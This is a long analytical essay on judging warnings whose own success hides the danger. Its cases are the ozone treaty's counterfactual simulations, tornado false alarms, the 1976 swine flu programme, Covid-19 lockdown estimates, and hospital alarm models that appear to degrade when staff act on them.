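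Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the scientists on that expedition had published their results. The first version required countries only to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments required a phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. In March 1988, after an international panel reported that ozone was also declining outside Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop.

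The order of events matters for judging the warning. Molina and Rowland identified the hazard and its mechanism before anyone observed damage to the ozone layer. The damage then appeared while emissions were still high, and investigators tested the proposed cause against other explanations. The forecasts were poor on both the amount and the location of the loss. But a forecast of a 2% to 4% loss, followed by the loss of a third of the ozone over Antarctica each spring, is hardly evidence of exaggeration.

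### The world avoided

No instrument can measure the size of the danger that the treaty removed, so atmospheric scientists estimate it with "world avoided" simulations, which are computer models of how the atmosphere would have changed without limits on CFCs.

The best-known example is *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), by Newman, Oman and colleagues. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would grow by 3% a year indefinitely. In their model, global ozone fell 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. The hole over Antarctica lasted all year. Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere persisted until about 2053, then almost vanished within five years because the air there had become cold enough for the cloud reactions that destroy ozone. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn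 had more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers.

Newman and colleagues kept the other greenhouse gases and sea temperatures the same as in a world with the treaty. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases, so this left out some of their effect. Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, let the ocean respond, and ozone still collapsed around the middle of the century. When they repeated the run without the cloud reactions in the lower stratosphere, ozone still collapsed, but later, so the collapse does not depend on the chemistry that scientists had missed in 1974. By 2070 the ozone-depleting gases trapped nearly as much extra heat as carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide together did in a moderate emissions scenario.

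Paul Young and colleagues (2021) added the effect on plants in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*. Strong ultraviolet light stunts many plants, which then take up less carbon. In their simulation of a world without the treaty, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, enough to add 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. The range is wide because biologists disagree about how sensitive plants are to ultraviolet light. This is also the least certain of the three results because most experiments have tested much smaller increases in ultraviolet light than the simulation produced.

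All three depend heavily on the growth of emissions. A rough calculation for CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, gives an idea of how heavily. In the late 1980s people released about 350,000 tonnes of it a year, and sunlight destroyed about 110,000 tonnes. A molecule of CFC-11 lasts about 52 years on average. If *B* is the amount in the air, *E* the yearly release and τ the lifetime, then:

yearly change in *B* = *E* − *B*/τ

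The table applies this from 1987 to 2065.

| Growth in emissions per year | Emissions in 2065, relative to 1987 | CFC-11 in the air in 2065, relative to 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 2% | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 3% | 10.0 | 12.5 |

The 67% loss is the figure for the bottom row, so it would be wrong to quote it as the result of slower growth. Even with no growth in emissions, the amount of CFC-11 would have nearly tripled, because people were releasing it about three times as fast as sunlight destroyed it. There was already an ozone hole in 1987. The evidence therefore still supports a serious hazard even if the growth assumption was too high, though it may not support a global collapse.

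Past production figures do not settle which row is right. CFC production grew much faster than 3% a year before 1974, but the companies that reported their output made about as much CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987 as in 1974. Production was flat partly because governments and shoppers responded to the warning by turning against spray cans. The growth rate from those years therefore does not show that 3% is too high an estimate of what would have happened with no response.

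These simulations also assume that people keep increasing production for decades while sunburn gets worse and the hole spreads, which is harder to defend. Governments would surely have acted at some point, perhaps in the 1990s. The simulations estimate the harm if no one ever responded, which must be larger than the benefit of acting in 1987 instead of 1997. (Epidemic scenario models have the same difficulty, since frightened people stay at home without an order.) Delay would still have done lasting damage. When Garcia and colleagues simulated stopping all emissions in the mid-2050s, ozone low in the tropical stratosphere recovered within a few years, but much of the polar loss remained when the simulation ended in 2070.

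Shorter simulations depend less on the assumed growth rate. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) ended their simulation in 2013 and found that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would already have been 40% larger by then.

Estimates of harm to people require further assumptions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2020), in *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model*, credits the treaty with preventing 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure does not allow for people covering up or staying indoors as sunlight became more dangerous, which many would have done. It is much less certain than the chlorine and ozone estimates it is based on.

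### CFC-11 and a lapse in compliance

Between about 2012 and 2018, someone broke the treaty, which gave the monitoring an unplanned test. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old refrigerators and foam would keep leaking it, but more slowly each year, so the amount in the air should have fallen at a steady or increasing rate.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They used the equation above, which gives emissions when *B* and τ are known, to calculate that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. A change in the winds might have caused part of the slowdown, but the difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new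 source in the north.

Rigby, Park and colleagues attributed at least 40% to 60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the banned gas. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some of the producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 average, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka and colleagues, 2021).

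The episode is good evidence that manufacturers would still use CFC-11 when they thought they would not be caught, which weakens the argument that better substitutes would have ended CFC use without a treaty. It also shows that scientists can raise an alarm and see the hazard decline after people respond, without waiting for a change in skin cancer, which would have taken decades and been impossible to attribute. But the extra emissions were only about 4% of the late-1980s total and stopped too soon to do measurable damage to the ozone layer, so they are not evidence for or against the claim that ozone would have collapsed in 2058.

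Success also depended on having monitoring stations in the right place. In November 2026, the parties to the Protocol discussed another mismatch between reported and measured emissions, of the powerful greenhouse gas HFC-23. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share emissions data voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new stations in regions that have few. Emissions from a factory making banned gases in such a region would still add to the global total, but investigators would find the factory much harder to locate.

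### Recovery and the claim that the threat was never serious

The Ozone Secretariat says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out, but the amount already in the air is declining slowly. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it has fallen by about a third since 2000 relative to the level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. In 2022, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. According to NOAA CSL's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the next assessment has been published and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

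An exemption in the treaty could push those dates back. Chemical companies may still make ozone-depleting substances as feedstock (raw material for other products), because negotiators expected its use to decline and only 0.5% of it to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on an April 2026 study in Nature Communications, which found that feedstock use instead grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks. The study estimates that this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. Without the delay, the study's date would be 2066, while WMO's is 2040, so the study seems to define recovery differently, and its estimate of the delay is more useful than its date.

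The hole varies too much from year to year to show whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. NOAA ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. The treaty was still working, but weather in the lower atmosphere disturbed the polar vortex less than usual, so a larger area stayed cold. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. The weather in any one year can easily hide a difference of that size, roughly 10% to 20%.

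Measurements closer to the harm can be even more misleading. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report on WMO's findings, states that yearly doses of ultraviolet light in Europe have risen by up to 20% since 1995. Four-fifths of the increase comes from a decline in cloud cover, so it does not prove that the treaty failed. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere is a much better guide to the treaty's effect, because governments aimed to reduce it and clouds do not change it.

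News coverage is poor evidence of whether a threat was serious. Editors drop a problem when governments have agreed what to do about it, and they also drop one that turns out to be imaginary. Ozone's absence from the news therefore doesn't show, as some people argue, that it was never a serious threat. The ozone hole still opens every spring, and in 2026 it covered more than twice the area of the United States.

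A better version of the objection is that people suffered only modest harm. That is true, but it describes the world after the response. Few people live under the hole. In the northern middle latitudes, where many people live, ozone is only about 2% below its 1964–1980 average, and a holiday nearer the equator makes a much bigger difference to someone's exposure. Campaigners who spoke as if the hole of the 1980s was already causing mass illness were wrong. But the releases of the late 1980s were far above what sunlight could remove, and the gases last half a century, so the damage would have continued long after anyone decided it had become intolerable.

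### Tornado warnings and the cost of false alarms

Tornado warnings avoid most of this argument. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as correct if a tornado occurs inside the warned area before the warning expires. If everyone in the tornado's path takes shelter and nobody is hurt, the warning still counts as correct, because sheltering doesn't affect the tornado. When tornadoes are scored instead of injuries, *e* is zero in the formulas for apparent precision and hit rate, so the apparent and true values are the same.

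Forecasters can therefore count their actual false alarms. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms by this definition, a precision of 25%. The count is imperfect because a tornado that crosses empty fields at night may go unreported, and officials are more likely to look for damage where they issued a warning, which inflates the hit rate. The warned area is also much larger than a tornado's path, so most people inside it see no tornado even when the warning was correct. These problems are small compared with that of scoring a warning by deaths, which sheltering can prevent.

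The method used to test tornado warnings would not work for CFCs, because the response to the ozone warning reduced the hazard itself. A forecast of rising chlorine would have failed the test because people acted on it. Chlorine readings instead show how far the response worked, and the chemistry of ozone depletion shows what the chlorine would have done.

False alarms matter because people may stop responding to warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009) tested this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, using American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared places with different false-alarm ratios, adjusting for tornado strength and other differences. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The false-alarm ratio had about as large an effect as warning time, so forecasters could not save lives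 just by issuing more warnings and accepting more false alarms.

That is the main finding in favour of a "cry wolf" effect, but it is based on casualties. Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, and places with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not measure. Survey results are mixed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report having protected themselves. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, found no such relationship. Its respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. False alarms probably reduce the response to warnings somewhat, but the size of the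 effect is uncertain and nobody has shown that people track the true false-alarm ratio.

Both surveys found that people's beliefs about the number of false alarms had little to do with the actual number. This is a problem for anyone whose warning works by removing the hazard. A family that sheltered from a tornado can learn from the local news whether one passed, but people who gave up spray cans had no similar way to learn what they had prevented. They may distrust the next warning as much as if the first had been false.

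## Epidemic warnings in 1976 and 2020

In an epidemic, people who avoid infection also avoid passing the virus on, so a response can shrink the hazard as well as the harm. That makes it easy to give a response too much credit. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, but the vaccine did not stop the original outbreak, which had ended before vaccinations began. In 2020 governments restricted daily life to slow a virus that killed millions anyway, and researchers still disagree about how many lives the restrictions saved.

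### The forecast of 1976

In January 1976, influenza broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the sick had A/Victoria, that winter's ordinary strain, but laboratories found a swine influenza virus in five soldiers, one of whom died on 4 February. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) counts 13 patients in all and estimates that up to about 230 trainees caught the virus.

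Swine flu rarely passed from person to person, but this virus clearly had. Most people under 50 had no antibodies to it, and it resembled the virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Some experts already thought a pandemic was due. On 13 February the virologist Edwin Kilbourne argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Those dates give only two intervals, which is very little evidence for a cycle.

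*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) traces how the forecast changed as it moved up through the government. On 10 March 1976, an advisory committee met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most members later recalled putting the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not tell each other these numbers. CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". On 15 March, David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

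Mathews had merged two forecasts, that the virus would spread and that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Someone who gave the virus a 20% chance of spreading, and a 20% chance of being that deadly if it spread, should have put the chance of both at 4%. With 2% for each, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500. Walter Dowdle, who ran CDC's laboratory at the time, writes in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that nobody at the committee meeting equated the virus with that of 1918. The million deaths were therefore not the experts' forecast. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole population.

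### The timing test

Vaccination began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, and no epidemic followed. The last known patient with swine flu had entered hospital on 9 February, nearly eight months before the first vaccinations, so the absence of an epidemic is not evidence that the vaccine worked.

The army had good evidence that the virus was gone. In the second half of February, according to Gaydos and colleagues, investigators sampled 95 patients at the base and found A/Victoria in 55 but swine flu in none. They also tested the blood of 39 new recruits in late February and again five weeks later, and none had developed antibodies to the swine virus. Laboratories never found the swine virus outside the base, although they documented 301 A/Victoria infections in the region that winter.

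The case illustrates a timing test, based on the fact that a response cannot explain a decline that began before it. The test requires only the dates when the hazard began to decline and when people first acted differently. It can rule out a response as the cause, but a precaution that people took before the decline may still have done nothing.

Defenders of the programme could argue instead that the vaccine prevented a second outbreak. Some experts feared that the virus was spreading unnoticed over the summer and would erupt in the autumn. The timing test does not rule out this claim, but other evidence counts heavily against it. The programme vaccinated about 19% of 213 million Americans. If each case would otherwise have infected 1.5 other people, even a perfect vaccine would have cut that only to about 1.2 at this coverage, and the epidemic would still have grown. Places with much less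 vaccination also had no large epidemics. Houston vaccinated only 10% of its adults, and most other countries had no mass programme. Neustadt and Fineberg mention a single American case that autumn, in Missouri, that doctors could not trace directly to pigs.

Nobody knows why the virus died out. The army kept new recruits in their company areas for two weeks and on the base for four to limit ordinary respiratory illness, and this may have contained the virus. The army had adopted this precaution before anybody identified the virus, so it was not a response to the warning. Competition from A/Victoria may also have helped.

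### Whether the government should have vaccinated

The vaccine did some harm. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis. The CDC showed no interest in a single case, but more reports arrived within a week, and the government suspended the programme in December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* reports 1,098 patients between October and January. About half of them (532) had recently been vaccinated, though only about a fifth of the population had received the vaccine.

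The same study estimates the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. A 2003 scientific review reached about the same figure, according to CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*. At that rate, 40 million vaccinations would have caused roughly 400 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about 1 in 2 million, which implies around 20 deaths.

The decision could still have been right despite these numbers. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 50,000 Americans. The expected loss was 1,000 lives, so a vaccine that prevented even a tenth of those deaths would, on average, have saved more people than it killed. Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, defend it similarly in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake.

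Their argument works against doing nothing, but the government could also have made the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus came back. Russell Alexander, a member of the advisory committee, favoured this and asked what evidence would lead officials to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Nobody answered. Sencer's staff objected that air travel could carry the virus across the country in days, while the vaccine took two weeks to work. That objection was serious in March but weaker by October, after a winter in the southern hemisphere without swine flu. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision, with no plan for reconsidering. Kilbourne disagreed, and still defended immediate vaccination decades later in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*.

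The public also failed to consider what would have happened without the vaccine. In October three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended vaccination. Donald Millar, who managed the programme at CDC, replied that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day. Some would therefore die soon after vaccination by coincidence. He could have published this figure before the programme started, when it might have prevented the panic.

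### What Report 9 projected

The best-known forecast of the Covid-19 pandemic was explicitly conditional, but many readers ignored the conditions. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the virus, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually called Report 9. The team simulated individual people who met at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

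They compared two strategies. Mitigation slows an epidemic without stopping its growth, which lowers peak demand on hospitals. Suppression cuts contacts enough to make infections fall, and it has to continue, at least intermittently, until a vaccine arrives. In the suppression scenarios, the government switched distancing and school closures on and off as the number of patients in intensive care rose and fell.

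| Scenario for Great Britain | Projected deaths |
| --- | --- |
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Best mitigation: isolation of the sick, household quarantine and distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 |
| Suppression by isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 |
| Suppression by isolation, distancing for everyone and closure of schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 |
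| Suppression by all four measures | 8,700–39,000 |

The suppression figures cover two years, and their ranges depend on how early the government acts. For the United States, the team projected 2.2 million deaths with no action and 1.1 to 1.2 million with the best mitigation.

Ferguson and colleagues called the no-action scenario unlikely and expected people to change their behaviour without orders. They used it as a baseline for comparing policies, much as atmospheric scientists use a world without the ozone treaty. The World Economic Forum (2020) kept the no-action condition in its summary but called the scenario the worst case. It was not quite the worst case, because the team estimated more British deaths (550,000) with a more contagious virus and left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

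The misreading began within days. On 25 March Neil Ferguson, who led the team, told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators reported that he had slashed his forecast from 500,000. He replied that the lower figure assumed the restrictions then in force, and that without them he still expected up to about 500,000 deaths. The 20,000 figure was within the range Report 9 had already given for all four measures. Other critics later repeated the mistake by comparing 510,000 or 2.2 million with the actual death toll and calling the model a failure.

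Report 9 was too optimistic when judged more fairly, against the scenarios closest to what people did. It projected fewer than 100,000 deaths over two years under even the weakest suppression policy in its table, but the United Kingdom had recorded more than 160,000 Covid-19 deaths by the end of March 2022. The comparison is rough, because the government followed none of the simulated policies exactly and more contagious variants appeared, but it gives little reason to think the team exaggerated.

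The no-action projection of 510,000 deaths was much less certain than it looked. The team estimated that 0.4% to 1.4% of infected people would die. If deaths rise in proportion to that rate, this uncertainty alone gives a range of about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths.

### Whether the threat was real and behaviour reduced it

The public argument about Report 9 mixed up three questions: whether the virus could have killed on that scale, whether changes in behaviour prevented many of the deaths, and whether legal orders prevented more deaths than voluntary changes would have. Someone can reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the third. But many people treated doubts about lockdowns as doubts about the virus, or treated the danger of the virus as proof that lockdowns worked.

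Blood tests helped measure the danger without assumptions about lockdowns. In the summer of 2020, Imperial's REACT-2 study tested about 100,000 adults in England and found antibodies in 6% of them. By then, roughly 50,000 people in England had died of Covid-19. At the same death rate, the 81% infected in the no-action scenario would have meant about 675,000 deaths. This estimate is probably too high, because the virus had hit care homes especially hard and some infected people had lost their antibodies, but it supports a death toll in the hundreds of thousands.

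The same survey is good evidence that behaviour mattered. If each case infects 2.4 others, an epidemic keeps growing until about 58% of people are immune. Infections in England fell in spring 2020, when only a small fraction of people had caught the virus, so it had not run out of people to infect. Warmer weather may have helped a little. Some critics suggested that many people were already immune, but that much immunity is hard to reconcile with the large second wave the following winter. By far the best explanation for the decline is that people had been meeting each other far less, though this leaves open how much they did so because the law required it.

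### The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted

The most influential attempt to quantify the effect of government measures was *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues at Imperial. It covered eleven countries up to 4 May 2020. Governments had missed most infections, so the team started from recorded deaths. They used the typical delay between infection and death, and the share of infected people who die, to estimate how many people caught the virus each day. From this they estimated how many others each case infected, known as *R*, and how much *R* fell when each government introduced a measure.

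They then ran the model again with *R* left at its starting value. They subtracted the observed deaths from the simulated ones and estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million). They also estimated that lockdown cut transmission by 81%. *The coronavirus response*, a critical account of the Imperial models, quotes both findings and describes how quickly they spread. It reports that the Belgian state cited the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

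The estimate of 3.1 million deaths prevented depends on an extreme counterfactual. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* puts the number infected at 12 to 15 million, or 3.2% to 4% of the population, so the eleven countries had about 375 million people. Adding the roughly 130,000 recorded deaths gives 3.2 million deaths without intervention, or about 0.9% of the population. If about 1% of infected people die, more than four in five people would have caught the virus by early May. The simulation therefore assumes that people keep going to work, school and restaurants as usual while most people they know catch the virus. This means the 3.1 million includes deaths that people would have prevented by taking precautions on their own. The Belgian state's figure, about 1% of Belgians, has the same defect when a government credits it all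 to its own policy.

Critics also questioned how the model divided the decline among the measures. Flaxman and colleagues stated in their abstract that they assumed *R* changed immediately when a government intervened, not gradually as people grew more careful. If *R* falls a little every day for two weeks because people read the news and stay at home, a model that allows changes only on the dates of government measures must assign the whole decline to those dates. Lockdown was usually the last measure before deaths began to fall, so the model could easily attribute to it a decline that people's own caution had already caused.

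The problem was visible in Sweden, where *R* fell without a lockdown. The model attributed most of the Swedish decline to a ban on public events, a measure that had little apparent effect in the other ten countries. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. They accepted that the measures had reduced transmission but concluded that nobody could reliably measure the effect of each one from these data. In their published reply, Flaxman and colleagues maintained that lockdown had a large effect. They had conceded in the original paper that they could not separate the effects of the other measures, because governments had introduced them so close together.

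In *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021) tested how much the result depended on the model. They applied another of Imperial's models, which estimated *R* from data on people's movements instead of the dates of government measures. In that model, lockdown had little or no benefit because *R* was usually already low when lockdown began. The model also fitted the data better. However, movement data cannot cleanly separate the effect of orders from that of voluntary caution, since people move less for both reasons. The comparison seriously weakens the 81% figure but does not prove that the true effect was zero.

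### The timing test in Britain

The timing test is harder to apply to Covid-19 than to swine flu because people die weeks after they catch the virus. Deaths in Britain peaked in April, after the lockdown of 24 March, but the test depends on when infections peaked. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021), the statistician Simon Wood worked backwards from deaths with fewer assumptions about how *R* could change. He found that fatal infections were probably already falling before the lockdown started, and that they began to fall in Sweden only a day or two later.

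If Wood is right, the stay-at-home order did not cause British infections to start falling, though it may have made them fall faster or for longer. The test also does not rule out the government's earlier actions as a cause of the decline. On 16 March the government had asked people to avoid unnecessary contact and travel, and it closed schools and pubs a few days later.

His result depends on the assumed delay between infection and death, and an error of a few days could put the peak on the other side of the lockdown. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), who included members of the Imperial team, disagreed with it in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, finding that only national lockdown consistently brought *R* below 1. In 1976 the response came months after the decline, so the exact day didn't matter. In March 2020 advice,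 fear, closures and orders all arrived within about ten days, too close together for the test to settle much.

### Voluntary change and legal orders

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) avoided this problem by comparing places with different legal orders. They used mobile-phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses. Some neighbouring counties belonged to the same local economy but had different orders, so they could compare similar businesses on either side of a border. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal orders explained only 7 of those points. Customers began staying away before the orders, and visits fell further where more people had died.

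This is strong evidence that most of the change in shopping was voluntary. It is weaker evidence about infections, because people also catch the virus at work, at school and in each other's homes. The orders' effect may also have been larger than it appears, if an order in one county frightened people in the next.

A small share of the change in behaviour can also have a large effect on an epidemic. If visits fell from 100 to 40, and would have fallen to 47 without orders, the orders prevented 15% of the visits people would otherwise have made. If infections fall in the same proportion, and *R* would have been 1.1 with voluntary caution alone, the orders bring it down to about 0.94. After ten rounds of infection, or about two months, daily infections would be 2.6 times their starting level without the orders and about half that level with them.

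Sweden is the most familiar comparison for judging the effect of voluntary change. It kept shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open, though it restricted large gatherings and visits to nursing homes. At the death rate in Report 9's no-action scenario for Britain, about 80,000 Swedes would have died. Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 Covid-19 deaths by the end of July 2020. Anyone who expected the no-action toll in every country without a lockdown order was badly wrong.

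But Sweden's death rate in the first wave was about five times Denmark's and ten times Norway's. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) combined data from other European countries into an artificial "Sweden" that resembled the real one before the lockdowns began. They estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced Swedish deaths in the first half of 2020 by about 38%. They also found that Swedes had cut their movements substantially without being ordered to, though less than people under lockdown.

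This estimate is also uncertain, because countries differed in how many infected travellers arrived in February and how well they protected nursing homes. Over 2020 to 2022, though, Sweden had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in Europe, partly because its neighbours had more of theirs later. A lockdown that only delays infections still saves lives if a vaccine arrives in the meantime, so the lower long-run figure doesn't show that a lockdown would have saved nobody in the spring of 2020.

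The two sides often quote different fractions from the same figures. Suppose a country would have 100,000 deaths if nobody changed their behaviour and 20,000 if people were only as careful as they chose to be. An order then reduces deaths by another 38%, to 12,400. Voluntary caution and the order together prevent 87,600 deaths, and the order accounts for 7,600 of them, or about 9%. A critic can correctly say that people prevented over 90% of the deaths by their own choice, and a defender can correctly say that the order cut the remaining toll by more than a third. A government that credits its order with preventing all 87,600 deaths overstates the order's effect more than elevenfold.

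### Later reviews

Reviews covering many more countries have not produced an agreed estimate of the effect of orders. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, note that governments acted at such similar times in the first wave that the effects of their measures are difficult to isolate. Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*, regard the measures' general effect on transmission as proven, but not the size of each measure's effect on deaths. They also note that behaviour can change without an order.

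Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2022) produced the lowest well-known estimate in *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19 Mortality*. They counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown and concluded that lockdowns in Europe and the United States had reduced deaths by only 0.2% on average. One study received most of the weight in that average, and they later raised the estimate to 3.2%. The Royal Society (2023), in *COVID-19: examining the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, found clear evidence that combinations of measures reduced transmission. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Herby and colleagues tried to estimate the added effect of compulsion, while much of the Royal Society's evidence did not separate voluntary from compulsory change.

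In November 2025, Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic reported on the government's decisions. It found that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, close to the estimate by Knock and colleagues. The figure depends on the kind of model that critics had disputed since 2020. The inquiry also thought that earlier restrictions, short of a lockdown, might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

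## Hospital alarms tested by experiment

Hospital alarms go off thousands of times a year, so investigators can hide some at random and compare what happens to the patients. These experiments provide some of the best evidence on how often a warning prevents what it predicts. Researchers studying Covid-19 restrictions could not repeat the spring of 2020 without them, so they had to compare countries.

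### From vital signs to a response

A deterioration alarm estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon become dangerously ill. A sepsis alarm estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simplest alarms add up points. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* describes one used in Queensland. Nurses or bedside monitors enter a patient's breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and alertness, and software converts these into a score from 0 to 8 or more. If the score is raised, nurses check the patient more often, and at the highest scores they call the medical emergency team at once.

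Other alarms use a statistical model trained on past patient records. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that the American health provider Kaiser Permanente built from about 650,000 hospital stays. It combines vital signs with laboratory tests, existing illnesses and time in hospital. Every hour it estimates the probability that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. An alert goes out when the estimate reaches 8%.

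Among patients with a risk of exactly 8%, 92 in 100 would not deteriorate in that time even if nobody responded, so many of the alerts are false alarms by design. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more patients, and at 8% the model already misses about half of those who deteriorate. The hospitals accept the false alarms because a death is far worse than wasting some of a nurse's time.

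Researchers usually use the AUC, or "area under the curve", to measure how well a model ranks patients. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kaiser's model scored 0.82. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed, scored 0.63 in an outside test at an academic centre, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and produced alerts in 18% of hospital stays.

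### The retraining error

A model's score can also fall because staff respond well to it. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of an alarm that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the drop doesn't happen, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

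Retraining the model on recent patients, the obvious remedy, can be dangerous. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a year with a certain danger sign, such as fast breathing with falling blood pressure. Under ordinary care, 300 of them deteriorate. A model trained on those records estimates their risk at 30%, far above the hospital's alarm threshold of 8%, so the alarm sounds for all of them. Staff give extra treatment, which prevents 80% of the deteriorations and leaves 60. In that year's records, the risk for patients with the sign is only 6%.

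If an analyst retrains the model on that year alone, the new model estimates these patients' risk at 6%. The alarm stops sounding for them, staff stop the extra treatment, and the number who deteriorate rises back to 300.

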